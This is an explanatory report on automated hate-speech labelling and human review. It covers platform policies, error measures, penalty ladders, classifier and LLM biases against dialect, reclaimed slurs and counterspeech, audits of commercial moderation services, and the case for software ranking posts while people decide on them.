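# Human review of automated hate-speech labels: how far it protects users from being wrongly labelled, and what it costs

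## How posts and accounts are labelled hateful, and how errors are counted

Automated hate-speech labelling is the use of software to mark posts, and sometimes whole accounts, as hateful. Social media companies adopted it because no staff could read everything people post, which amounts to billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Researchers use the same kind of software to estimate how much hate speech circulates and who writes it. The software misses some hateful posts and marks some innocent ones as hateful. An author whose innocent post is marked may lose the post, then the ability to post, and eventually the account. One common remedy is to have people check the labels. They can do so at several points, and the choice matters to authors whose harmless posts are removed.

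### What the label means

Each platform writes its own rule on hate speech, and a label can be judged right or wrong only against that rule. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines the offence as a direct attack on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, on the basis of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics are race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness. Comparing members of a religion to rats breaks the rule, but criticising immigration policy or the religion's doctrines generally does not.

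Much offensive language falls outside this definition. Calling a neighbour a moron, for example, is offensive but does not attack a protected group. Researchers often use the word toxicity for the wider category of rude or disrespectful language. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, distinguishes toxicity from hate speech because toxic language need not target anyone for belonging to a group. If a platform enforces a hate-speech rule with software built to detect toxicity, every merely rude post that the software marks counts as an error.

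Meta also permits slurs and hateful quotations when the speaker wants to condemn them, report them or reclaim the word, provided the intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may still remove the post. An earlier version of the policy banned "I hate" and "I despise" when aimed at a protected group, but the current list does not include them. Removing a post for using these expressions could therefore count as an error now, even if it was correct under the earlier version.

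### The route of a single post

A user might write a comment quoting a slur that a stranger shouted at her on a bus and add that nobody should have to put up with it. Meta's exception allows this comment.

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the British communications regulator wrote after two years of work with six companies, describes the usual sequence. The platform first compares an upload with a database of material it has already banned. If nothing matches, the upload appears within seconds. The platform then detects possible hate speech through reports from other users or through a classifier, which is software that scores how likely a post or account is to be hateful. In Meta's (2022) description of its own set-up, one model predicts whether the content is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system acts on that prediction. It deletes the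 content, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to a reviewer, a person who decides whether it breaks the rules.

The enforcement system acts when the score passes a threshold, and a platform can set several thresholds. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022, each scored from 0 to 1. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers unless they changed their settings to show all comments. Above a second, higher threshold, it deleted the comment at once and warned the author, and an author with one recent violation also could not post for a day. The classifier looked for violence and incitement, but Meta describes the same division between prediction and enforcement for hate speech. A user's report can still lead to the removal of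 a comment that scored low, and other systems can exempt one that scored high.

If the bus comment scores in the uncertain middle, it joins a queue for human review. Platforms use the scores to decide which posts reviewers read and in what order. Meta also considers how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing the post and how likely it is to break the rules. A comment that few people have seen can therefore wait a long time. Ofcom notes that the platform can leave the comment up until a reviewer reaches it, which spares innocent posts but gives hateful ones more readers, or take it down in the meantime, which limits the spread of hateful posts but also hides innocent ones.

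If the score is high enough, the system deletes the comment automatically, and Ofcom notes that human review may or may not follow. Meta wrote in 2023 that most of its removals happened automatically. In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Kantor (2020) reported for the company that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 95% before any user complained, up from 23.6% at the end of 2017. This percentage does not measure whether the removals were right.

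The balance between software and people has shifted since then and is still shifting. Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically in January 2025, according to the Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian advocacy group, in *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, its reply to Meta's testimony before a royal commission. Hate-speech removals on Facebook fell by 79%. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* set out a plan to go "AI-first" wherever newer systems had consistently outperformed the company's existing ones in testing.

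If Meta removes the bus comment, it notifies the author, who can object in the app. If Meta agrees that it made a mistake, it restores the comment and cancels the penalty, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*.

### Where people come in

People can take part in this process at four stages. In the first, annotators label posts to train a classifier, and reviewers' later decisions are added to the training examples. The annotators' judgement affects every score, but they never see the bus comment. They also disagree with one another. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of mostly implicit toxic statements on which annotators reached only moderate agreement about harm and intent.

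In review before action, a reviewer reads the flagged post and decides what to do before the platform acts on it, so a wrongful label can be caught before it affects the author. Some services have moderators read everything before publication, which Ofcom calls relatively rare.

On appeal, a person may review the comment, but only after it has been removed and only if its author objects. The appeal can reverse the removal, though the author will already have missed hours or days of the conversation.

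Quality audits come later still, when auditors check a sample of past decisions, made by software or by reviewers, against the policy. Meta's *Precision*, last updated in December 2025, describes how the company has people label samples of the posts it has acted on, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties. An audit can reveal a badly set threshold and so protect future authors, without helping an author who was already wrongly labelled and whose comment prompted no complaint. Auditors also make mistakes, and *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) treats disagreement between them as a separate risk.

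The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to any of these. Kath and colleagues describe large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, being used at every stage from labelling to audit, so platforms must now decide whether to involve a person at each one. Under Meta's 2026 plan, people write the policies, train and test the systems, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A company could run such a system, truthfully say it has humans in the loop, and delete the bus comment without anyone having read it.

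### The measures of error

The bus comment, if the system labels it hateful, is a false positive, or wrongful label: a post that carries the label but is not hateful under the rule in force. A false negative is hate speech that the system fails to label. Four rates describe how common these things are:

- The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the system labels hateful.
- Precision is the share of posts labelled hateful that really are.
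- Recall is the share of all hateful posts that the system labels.
- Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hateful.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The two are easy to confuse, but when hate speech is rare, a classifier can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision.

In a worked example, 3,000 of 1,000,000 posts (0.3%) are hateful, and the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

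| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Innocent posts | 9,970 | 987,030 | 997,000 |
| All posts | 12,370 | 987,630 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier clears 99% of innocent posts, but only 2,400 of the 12,370 posts it flags are hateful, a precision of about 19%. Roughly four flags in five are wrong because innocent posts are so common that the 1% wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of hateful posts that are caught. Reviewers who read the flagged posts before any action is taken can improve precision, by an amount that depends on how accurately they judge.

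The general formula, with *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same classifier's precision varies greatly with prevalence. If 30% of posts were hateful, precision would be 97%. At 0.1%, it would be 7%. A precision figure from a test collection therefore applies to a live feed only if hateful posts are about as common in both. For half the flags to be right at a prevalence of 0.3%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.24% with no loss of recall. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but normally lowers recall too, and Ofcom treats the trade-off between the two kinds of error as each company's decision.

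Overall accuracy, the share of all posts that the system labels correctly, is almost useless here. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate, compared with 98.9% for the classifier in the example. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* also points out that developers often define accuracy as agreement with human labels, and that the humans have biases of their own. All the measures above have the same problem, because they depend on someone's judgement of which posts are hateful.

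Precision alone can also mislead. In *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), the regulator Ofcom ran two classifiers on the same labelled collection of social media posts. Perspective API, a widely used Google tool that scores toxicity, had a precision of 0.79. HateXplain, which its makers had trained on similar data, had a precision of 0.78. But Perspective's recall was 0.13 and HateXplain's was 0.78, so Perspective missed 87 of every 100 hateful posts and HateXplain missed 22. Ofcom warns that Perspective may do far better on other data.

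### Reading the published figures

Companies publish some of these measures, but with different denominators. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure, but as a share of all content rather than of enforcement actions: the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people produced in the third quarter of 2025.

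The two figures are compatible. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of all content in that quarter. If it had removed the full 1% and got 9% of those removals wrong, the wrongful removals would be 0.09% of everything posted. The smaller figure is close to a false positive rate, because nearly all content is innocent, and the larger one is 100% minus precision. Even a small error rate can mean many mistakes, because Meta counts its quarterly content in the hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. None of these figures is specific to hate speech. They cover most of Meta's enforcement under all its policies, including decisions by people, so they can't be compared directly with the 19% in the example, which describes a classifier's flags before anyone has checked them.

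Recall and prevalence are harder to measure, because auditors have to find hate speech that the system missed. A random sample of 10,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.3% contains about 30 hateful ones, so the labelling is slow and the estimate is rough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) addresses this by using a model to guide the sampling and an LLM to label the posts.

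Meta defines "prevalence" as the share of views that are of hate speech, which differs from the prevalence in the example. Kantor gave it as 0.10% to 0.11% on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020, or 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views. A hateful post with a million readers therefore adds far more to the figure than one with three. Researchers who have measured prevalence on Twitter face the same choice of unit.

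The Online Hate Prevention Institute objects that Meta's prevalence figure barely moved when hate-speech removals fell by 79%. The group argues that either Meta had been removing large amounts of material that nobody would have seen, or the measure fails to capture what users do see. Other explanations are possible, because some of the earlier removals may have been false positives, which would never have counted towards prevalence, and Meta also shortened its list of banned expressions. Still, a steady share of views is not enough on its own to establish whether a platform is catching as much hate speech as before.

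### From wrongful posts to wrongful penalties

Even when the false positive rate per post is low, a user who posts often can have a high chance of being wrongly labelled at least once. If each innocent post has a probability *f* of receiving a wrongful label, the chance that a user who writes *n* such posts gets at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a false positive rate of 1%, a user who writes 100 innocent posts a year has about a 63% chance of at least one wrongful label and about an 8% chance of three or more. At a rate of 0.1%, a user who writes 1,000 innocent posts a year also has a 63% chance of at least one.

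Platforms penalise users more heavily as labels accumulate. Meta turns some removals into strikes, which are marks against the account. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, a strike expires after a year, most posts more than 90 days old earn none, and several removals at once may count as one strike if the user received no separate notice of each. On Facebook, the first strike usually brings a warning. Two to six strikes bring limits on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven and the tenth for thirty. If every wrongful label became a strike and no appeal succeeded, the 8% of users with three or more wrongful labels would face restrictions without having broken a rule.

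This arithmetic assumes that each innocent post has the same 1% risk of being wrongly labelled, whoever wrote it and whatever happened to the author's other posts. In practice, errors cluster. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial classifiers rely on group words such as "black" and over-flag reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech, so a person who regularly writes about such subjects faces this risk repeatedly. Errors also cluster in time. Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025. Its systems also act on near-copies of content it has already banned, so one wrong decision can spread to every copy.

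In an invented example of clustering, every user writes 100 innocent posts a year and the average false positive rate is 1%, but the rate is 0.2% for nine users in ten and 8.2% for the rest.

| Chance in a year of | At least 1 wrongful label | 3 or more | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1% | 63% | 8% | 0.007% |
| Nine in ten, at 0.2% | 18% | 0.1% | close to 0 |
| One in ten, at 8.2% | over 99.9% | 99% | 72% |
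| All users in the clustered case | 26% | 10% | 7% |

Far fewer people now receive any wrongful label, but the number who reach seven, enough for a posting ban under Facebook's penalty ladder, rises about a thousandfold. Virtually all of them are in the unlucky tenth. The average rate is the same in both cases, so an audit that reported only that rate would not show the difference.

Strikes can also lead Meta to disable an account. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, first examined this process in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). According to the Board, Meta disables an account either when its strikes reach a threshold, with separate thresholds for standard and severe strikes, or after a single sufficiently grave violation. The Board agreed with the ban in the case before it, which involved threats of violence against a journalist, but criticised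 the published rules as hard to follow and in places contradictory. For instance, in Meta's *Disabling accounts*, a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, whereas the Facebook ladder sets it at ten. Instagram has no temporary suspensions, so after restricting an account from broadcasting live, Meta's next step is to disable it.

When users report an account rather than a single post, Meta reviews its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts, so an uncorrected wrongful strike becomes part of the evidence. Meta also has models that make "predictions about people and content", and it may restrict or disable accounts for signals such as liking or saving violating posts, or belonging to groups it has removed under its more severe policies. A user who loses an account because of such signals has no single post to defend. The examples Meta gives of these policies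 cover child sexual exploitation and human exploitation, not hate speech.

Researchers who want to count hateful users can classify accounts by a simpler rule, such as a minimum number of flagged posts, and the earlier arithmetic then applies to users. If 1% of harmless posts are wrongly flagged and each user has 100 posts, requiring one flagged post would label 63% of innocent users hateful, and requiring three would label 8%. If 1% of users were hateful and the three-post rule caught all of them, they would still make up only about 11% of the accounts it labelled.

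## Which users are wrongly labelled, and why

A classifier is trained on posts that annotators have labelled. It learns which words and phrases go with the label "hateful" and gives a high score to new posts that contain them. Harmless posts can contain them too, as when a gay man describes himself or a woman quotes a slur that a stranger shouted at her. Classifiers therefore tend to mislabel posts by people in the groups that hate speech targets, and by people who write about those groups. Tests in 2026 suggest that LLMs make some of these mistakes less often than older classifiers, but still handle reclaimed slurs badly.

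### Insults mistaken for hate

"You are human garbage" is abusive, but it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group, so it is not hate speech under Meta's definition. Classifiers have long confused the two. In 2017 Thomas Davidson and three colleagues had crowdworkers sort 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither, because earlier projects had counted every use of certain words as hate. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on these tweets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). Its precision was 0.96 for offensive language but only 0.32 for hate speech, meaning that crowdworkers had given a different label to about two in three of the tweets it labelled as hate speech.

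That classifier worked from counts of words and short phrases. LLMs do much better but still show the same confusion. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four LLMs from Chinese companies in September 2026 on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test sentences. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. But all four got the same 26 sentences wrong, when about three would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Of those 26, 24 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, including "You are human garbage". Wang and Song conclude that the models' labels reflect a wider definition of hate speech than HateCheck's. On a platform that uses the narrower definition, users who post such abuse would still be wrongly labelled.

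Researchers can also make this mistake by using a toxicity score to measure hate speech. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs. Some of those papers used the toxicity score to report findings about hate speech or other subjects without mentioning that it measures something different. Such a study could count someone who swears at a referee as a hateful user.

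### Identity words treated as evidence of hate

The best-known example is "I am a gay man". In 2018, Dixon and colleagues reported that Perspective gave this sentence a high toxicity score in Jigsaw's own evaluation. Davidson and colleagues explain that the training comments often used "gay" as an insult, so the model learned to treat the word itself as toxic.

To measure how identity words affect hate-speech scores, Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit of five commercial moderation services swapped single words in otherwise identical sentences. It used 34 pairs of words, comparing, for instance, "Being gay is great" with "Being straight is great". On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average. If the threshold were 0.7, that increase would be enough for a post that otherwise scored 0.5 to be labelled hate speech. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised scores by only 0.05, and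 words for Latino people mostly lowered them. The association between identity words and hate may come from training data. Annotators had labelled 85% of the real posts used for these swaps hateful, although the identity words in them were neutral. A classifier trained on posts like these would learn to treat the words as signs of hate, because most of the examples containing them are labelled hateful.

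The newer models show much less of this. When Wang and Song inserted each of seven groups into the same 96 harmless sentences, most of the differences between groups disappeared. The largest apparent gap was in GLM-5.3-Flash, which wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On identical sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about eight points. Of the model's 13 false positives for Black people, 8 were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The test sentences are short and artificial, and real posts may bring out associations that they don't.

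A different inequality remained after the swap. Two of the four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations tended to describe these sentences as personal dislike.

### African American English and reclaimed slurs

African American English, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, includes a form of the n-word, ending in -a, that speakers commonly use among themselves without hostility. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) quotes a tweet in which the writer corrects someone about whether a place is in Flint or Detroit, addresses them with this word and calls them a dumbass. Annotators had marked the writer as a hateful user.

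Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and ran them on two much larger sets: 1.1 million tweets by people whose language resembled that used in Black neighbourhoods in the United States, and 14.5 million by people whose language resembled that used in white ones. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labelled 4.9% of the first set as hate speech and 1.9% of the second. Another, trained on about 92,000 tweets, labelled 11.1% of the first set and 6.1% of the second. In nearly every comparison, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the first set.

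These are flagging rates, and nobody checked how many of the flagged tweets were hateful. The paper argues that the white-aligned set should, if anything, contain more racist speech. It also tests whether particular words explain the gap. The n-word in its -a form was fifteen times as common in the black-aligned tweets. Among tweets that contained it, the gap reversed, with the classifier trained on the 2017 data labelling 58% of the black-aligned ones hateful and 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the larger collection flagged black-aligned tweets 2.7 times as often. So slurs explain part of the disparity, and other features of the language explain the rest.

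Some of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English were associated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to label such tweets offensive when told which dialect they were reading. Human reviewers who share the annotators' habits will confirm the classifier's mistakes.

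Other communities have reclaimed slurs too. In a 2021 study of drag queens, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that Perspective over-flagged LGBTQ people's speech. Some slurs also have unrelated meanings. *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?* gives the example of a slur for transgender people that car enthusiasts use to mean a transmission.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether LLMs can tell a reclaimed slur from a hostile one. They used 300 posts from the corpus behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Chance and Chang used Cohen's kappa to compare the majority judgement with the labels from Perspective and eight LLM systems, four general-purpose and four built for moderation. Kappa is 0 when agreement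 is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across the three slurs it ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word it was negative for nearly every system and reached at most 0.04.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and both needed explicit definitions in the prompt to do so. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post, but it was designed to screen requests to chatbots, so a tool chosen for social media would probably do better. The community annotators also had an advantage, because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which the text of a post often doesn't show.

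Changing the prompt to prevent these errors has had mixed results. Chance and Chang added a line to the prompt for ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. The model had become more lenient overall, which protected innocent authors at the risk of missing more abuse. Definitions brought the verdicts of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the community's, but moved those of Llama 3 and WildChat further away. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better, though GLM's errors on HateCheck suggest that the problem remains.

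### Quotation, jokes and intent

The comment about the bus repeats a slur to condemn it. Researchers call this counterspeech, meaning speech that answers or challenges hate. Software tends to mislabel it because of the words it quotes, a problem Gligorić and colleagues documented in 2024. Wang and Song tested four models on sentences that quoted hate to challenge it. The worst, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173, or about 16%. In its explanations, it often identified the words as quoted but still counted them against the author. The errors were spread evenly across the groups mentioned, so the people at risk here are those who report and argue against abuse, whichever group it targets.

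The design of the older tools made this worse. Perspective scored each text without information about who wrote it or what it replied to, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues note that it processed only the first 501 characters. If a post quoted abuse at length and condemned it at the end, Perspective could have scored the quotation alone.

Users can be wrongly labelled for their own words when a classifier doesn't account for what they meant. For example, ToxicBERT, an open classifier, labelled a joking threat to kill someone over the dishes as toxic and threatening. The example comes from *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025), a review of platform policies, datasets and detection models. The review notes that platform policies often depend on intent. Meta makes an exception for quoted slurs, and TikTok's definition of hate speech covers content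 that "intends to or does attack" a protected group. Most models, however, learn from short texts with a single label that doesn't record the author's intent.

The review recommends giving annotators and models more context, such as the surrounding conversation and the user's history. According to the review, annotators may then agree less often because they interpret the context differently, the work takes longer, and someone has to look through more of the user's past posts. A human reader would probably recognise the remark about the dishes as a joke without this context. But a reviewer who sees only the post may judge a slur between two strangers' accounts no better than the classifier does.

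### Error rates in five commercial services

Smaller websites often buy moderation from a technology company, so the flaws of one service can affect users on many sites. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They used four collections of labelled text. Civil Comments has fairly long comments, HateXplain has short, explicit posts, SBIC has posts that imply stereotypes, and ToxiGen has mostly machine-written sentences with few slurs. The table gives each service's false positive rate.

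| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The rate of wrongful flags depends as much on the kind of text as on the service. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the ToxiGen collection and 42.3% of another, and every service wrongly flagged at least 41% of HateXplain. A low rate can also mean that a service flagged very little. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, while Google flagged more than half of the harmless texts in Civil Comments but missed under 2% of the hateful ones. The auditors think that poorly chosen thresholds explain some of the errors.

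To compare target groups, they used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss would score 50%. For each group, half of the test texts concerned that group and half came from the whole collection. These are the results on Civil Comments:

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
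|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92% | 72% | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Black | 86% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 87% |
| Disabled | 96% | 45% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Female | 95% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 94% |
| Jewish | 91% | 58% | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Latino | 95% | 73% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| LGBTQ | 85% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 86% |
| Muslim | 89% | 57% | 63% | 74% | 89% |

Texts about Black and LGBTQ people had the two lowest AUC scores at every service except Google's. A low AUC can mean wrongful flags, missed hate or both, but the auditors report that harmless texts about these two groups were especially likely to be flagged. The groups are those mentioned in a text, and its author may not belong to them.

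Google's service had the most extreme result, on ToxiGen. Of 400 sentences about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate for some groups reached 99%. Some of these errors may come from how the auditors read the scores. Google's service also rates texts for topics such as religion and health, and the auditors took the highest score among the categories they considered relevant. If they included those topics, a neutral sentence about Judaism would have scored high for being about religion. A website that used the service in the same way would have made the same mistakes, and Google tells customers in its documentation not to rely on the scores for accuracy.

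Two of the auditors then classified 928 false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen by cause, helped by a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the score. The table shows the main causes as a share of each service's sampled errors.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
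| Slur in a non-hateful use | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Reclaimed word | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Attack on an unprotected target | 4% | 2% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Hateful after all | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

The last row contains texts the two auditors thought the service was right to flag. They were unsure about a further 9% to 17%, even though they read carefully and had time to discuss each case, so the false positive rates above are also estimates.

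All these figures describe the services as they were in 2024. Perspective's makers retrained it without announcing every change, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a case in which a later version rated as non-toxic about 10,000 texts that an earlier version had rated toxic. Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help customers move elsewhere. It handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, so many websites have had to look for a replacement, and LLMs are the obvious candidates.

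LLMs can generate a confidence rating with each label, which a platform could use to send doubtful cases to a reviewer. In Wang and Song's tests, this worked well for some models. But for MiniMax, 84% of the wrong answers had a confidence rating of 0.9 or more, so a platform that sent reviewers only the uncertain cases would have left most of the model's mistakes unreviewed.

### Labels on people

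Some classifiers label whole accounts. This approach is appealing because a few users produce much of the hate. The think tank Demos found in 2017 that 6% of users had sent half of the Islamophobic tweets in its collection. These classifiers can use a person's past posts, account activity and connections to others. Ahmed and colleagues tested several on a Twitter dataset of 100,386 users, linked by who had retweeted whom. Crowdworkers had read the tweets of 4,972 of these users and labelled 544 users hateful.

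The most accurate classifier used GraphSAGE, which describes each user by combining the user's own features with those of the accounts around them. It found 77% of the users crowdworkers had judged hateful, but 54% of the users it labelled hateful were not hateful according to the crowdworkers. About 11% of users in the dataset were hateful, which is unusually high. If 1% were hateful, and the classifier found the same share of them and wrongly labelled the same share of the other users, about 93% of the users it labelled hateful would be wrongly labelled.

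Ahmed and colleagues tested whether information about networks would reduce racial bias. They identified 136 African American users from their language, checked them by hand, and compared false positive rates.

| Information used | African American users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Text and account activity | 20.3% | 14.8% |
| The same, plus simple network measures | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0% | 11.1% |

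A user's social network may provide context that a tweet lacks. African American users tend to be connected to one another, so a classifier given those connections could learn that a word means something different in that part of the network, without being given the user's race.

The zero in the table is weak evidence that the classifier rarely mislabels African American users as hateful. Crowdworkers had labelled 8 of the 136 users hateful, which leaves 128 who could be false positives, and with so few people a true rate of 2% could easily produce none. The classifier's accuracy in this group was 94.2%, which implies that it missed all eight users labelled hateful, so it seems to have labelled no African American user hateful. About half of those eight turned out to be the crowdworkers' mistakes, and the classifier was right about them. But at least one of the others had posted anti-LGBT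 hate, and Twitter had suspended the account. The classifier may have learned to exempt users in one part of the network more than to assess what they posted.

GraphSAGE can also wrongly label users as hateful because of their neighbours in the network. More than half of the users it wrongly labelled had hateful neighbours, compared with 3% of those it correctly cleared. A retweet creates a link whatever the reason for it, so the classifier can fail to distinguish a journalist who retweets racists to expose them from their supporters. The wrongly labelled users also used about 16% more words from lists of hateful terms and wrote more negative tweets, so their neighbours were probably not the only reason for the errors. Ahmed and colleagues believe that GraphSAGE is less prone to guilt by association than earlier network methods, because it uses what the neighbours write as well as who they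 are.

In one study, researchers read the tweets of a sample of misclassified users and found that many of the classifier's apparent errors were actually the crowdworkers'. Of 20 users whom the classifier had apparently wrongly called hateful, 5 were hateful. Among the users it had apparently missed, 40% were harmless people whom the crowdworkers had mislabelled as hateful. One had written angrily against the genocide of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, and about a third of the mislabelled users were African Americans using words such as the n-word within their own community. These errors occurred even though at least three people had judged each user.

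### What a wrongful label does to a user

Deletion and suspension are the most visible penalties. Platforms can also restrict a post by age or country, hold it back temporarily, attach a warning or stop recommending it. An author may not notice that a post is no longer recommended, and someone who doesn't know about a penalty has no reason to contest it.

Wrongful removal of posts about disability has also led disabled users to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms, according to research cited by Hartmann and colleagues. When people who answered hate speech leave, other users lose that counterspeech. According to *X under Musk's leadership*, members of communities that speak minority dialects often report that platforms censor them disproportionately. These reports can't establish an error rate, but they fit the pattern in the tests.

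Research exposes wrongly labelled users in a different way. The dataset Ahmed and colleagues used was on Kaggle, a public website for sharing data, with the crowdworkers' mistakes in it. Nobody lost an account as a result, but the users were not told about the labels and could not appeal. Papers about hate speech also quote tweets word for word, as theirs does, and a reader who searches for the exact words may find the person who posted them.

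The effects of a mistaken label can outlast the post. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers used Perspective to remove text it labelled toxic from LLM training data. When the filter wrongly removes posts in African American English or posts that use reclaimed slurs, the models learn from fewer examples of that language, and platforms now use such models to judge it.

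## Four views on who should decide

Software can mistake a quoted slur for an attack, and people who study moderation disagree about how to catch such mistakes. Some want software to rank posts and people to decide what to do with them. Meta now wants newer AI to decide most cases under human supervision. In January 2025 it took the different step of removing fewer posts and acting only when its systems were more certain. Some scholars argue that checking single decisions is a poor safeguard, whoever does it, and that platforms and regulators should concentrate on how the whole system works. A platform can combine these approaches, as Meta does, but each requires spending money and attention on different things.

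### Software ranks and people decide

The fullest case for this arrangement comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which examined Twitter in September 2022, the month before Elon Musk bought it. The study sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day and had three native speakers label each one under Twitter's own policy. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The study then tested whether software could identify them.

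No classifier detected hate speech well enough to be used without human review. The researchers tested Perspective, the most popular open classifiers in each language, and GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they gave no examples to learn from. At any threshold, a classifier either flagged many harmless tweets or missed much of the hate. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Insults were the main problem. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores were offensive but didn't attack a protected group.

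The same scores were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. In a million tweets, the 32,000 with the highest scores would include roughly 1,450 hateful ones. If the platform deleted all 32,000, it would wrongly delete about 30,550. If people reviewed them first, they would read about 22 tweets for each hateful one they found. They could skip the other 968,000 tweets, but would miss the other half of the hateful ones. A score can therefore be far too unreliable for deleting tweets and still save reviewers most of their reading.

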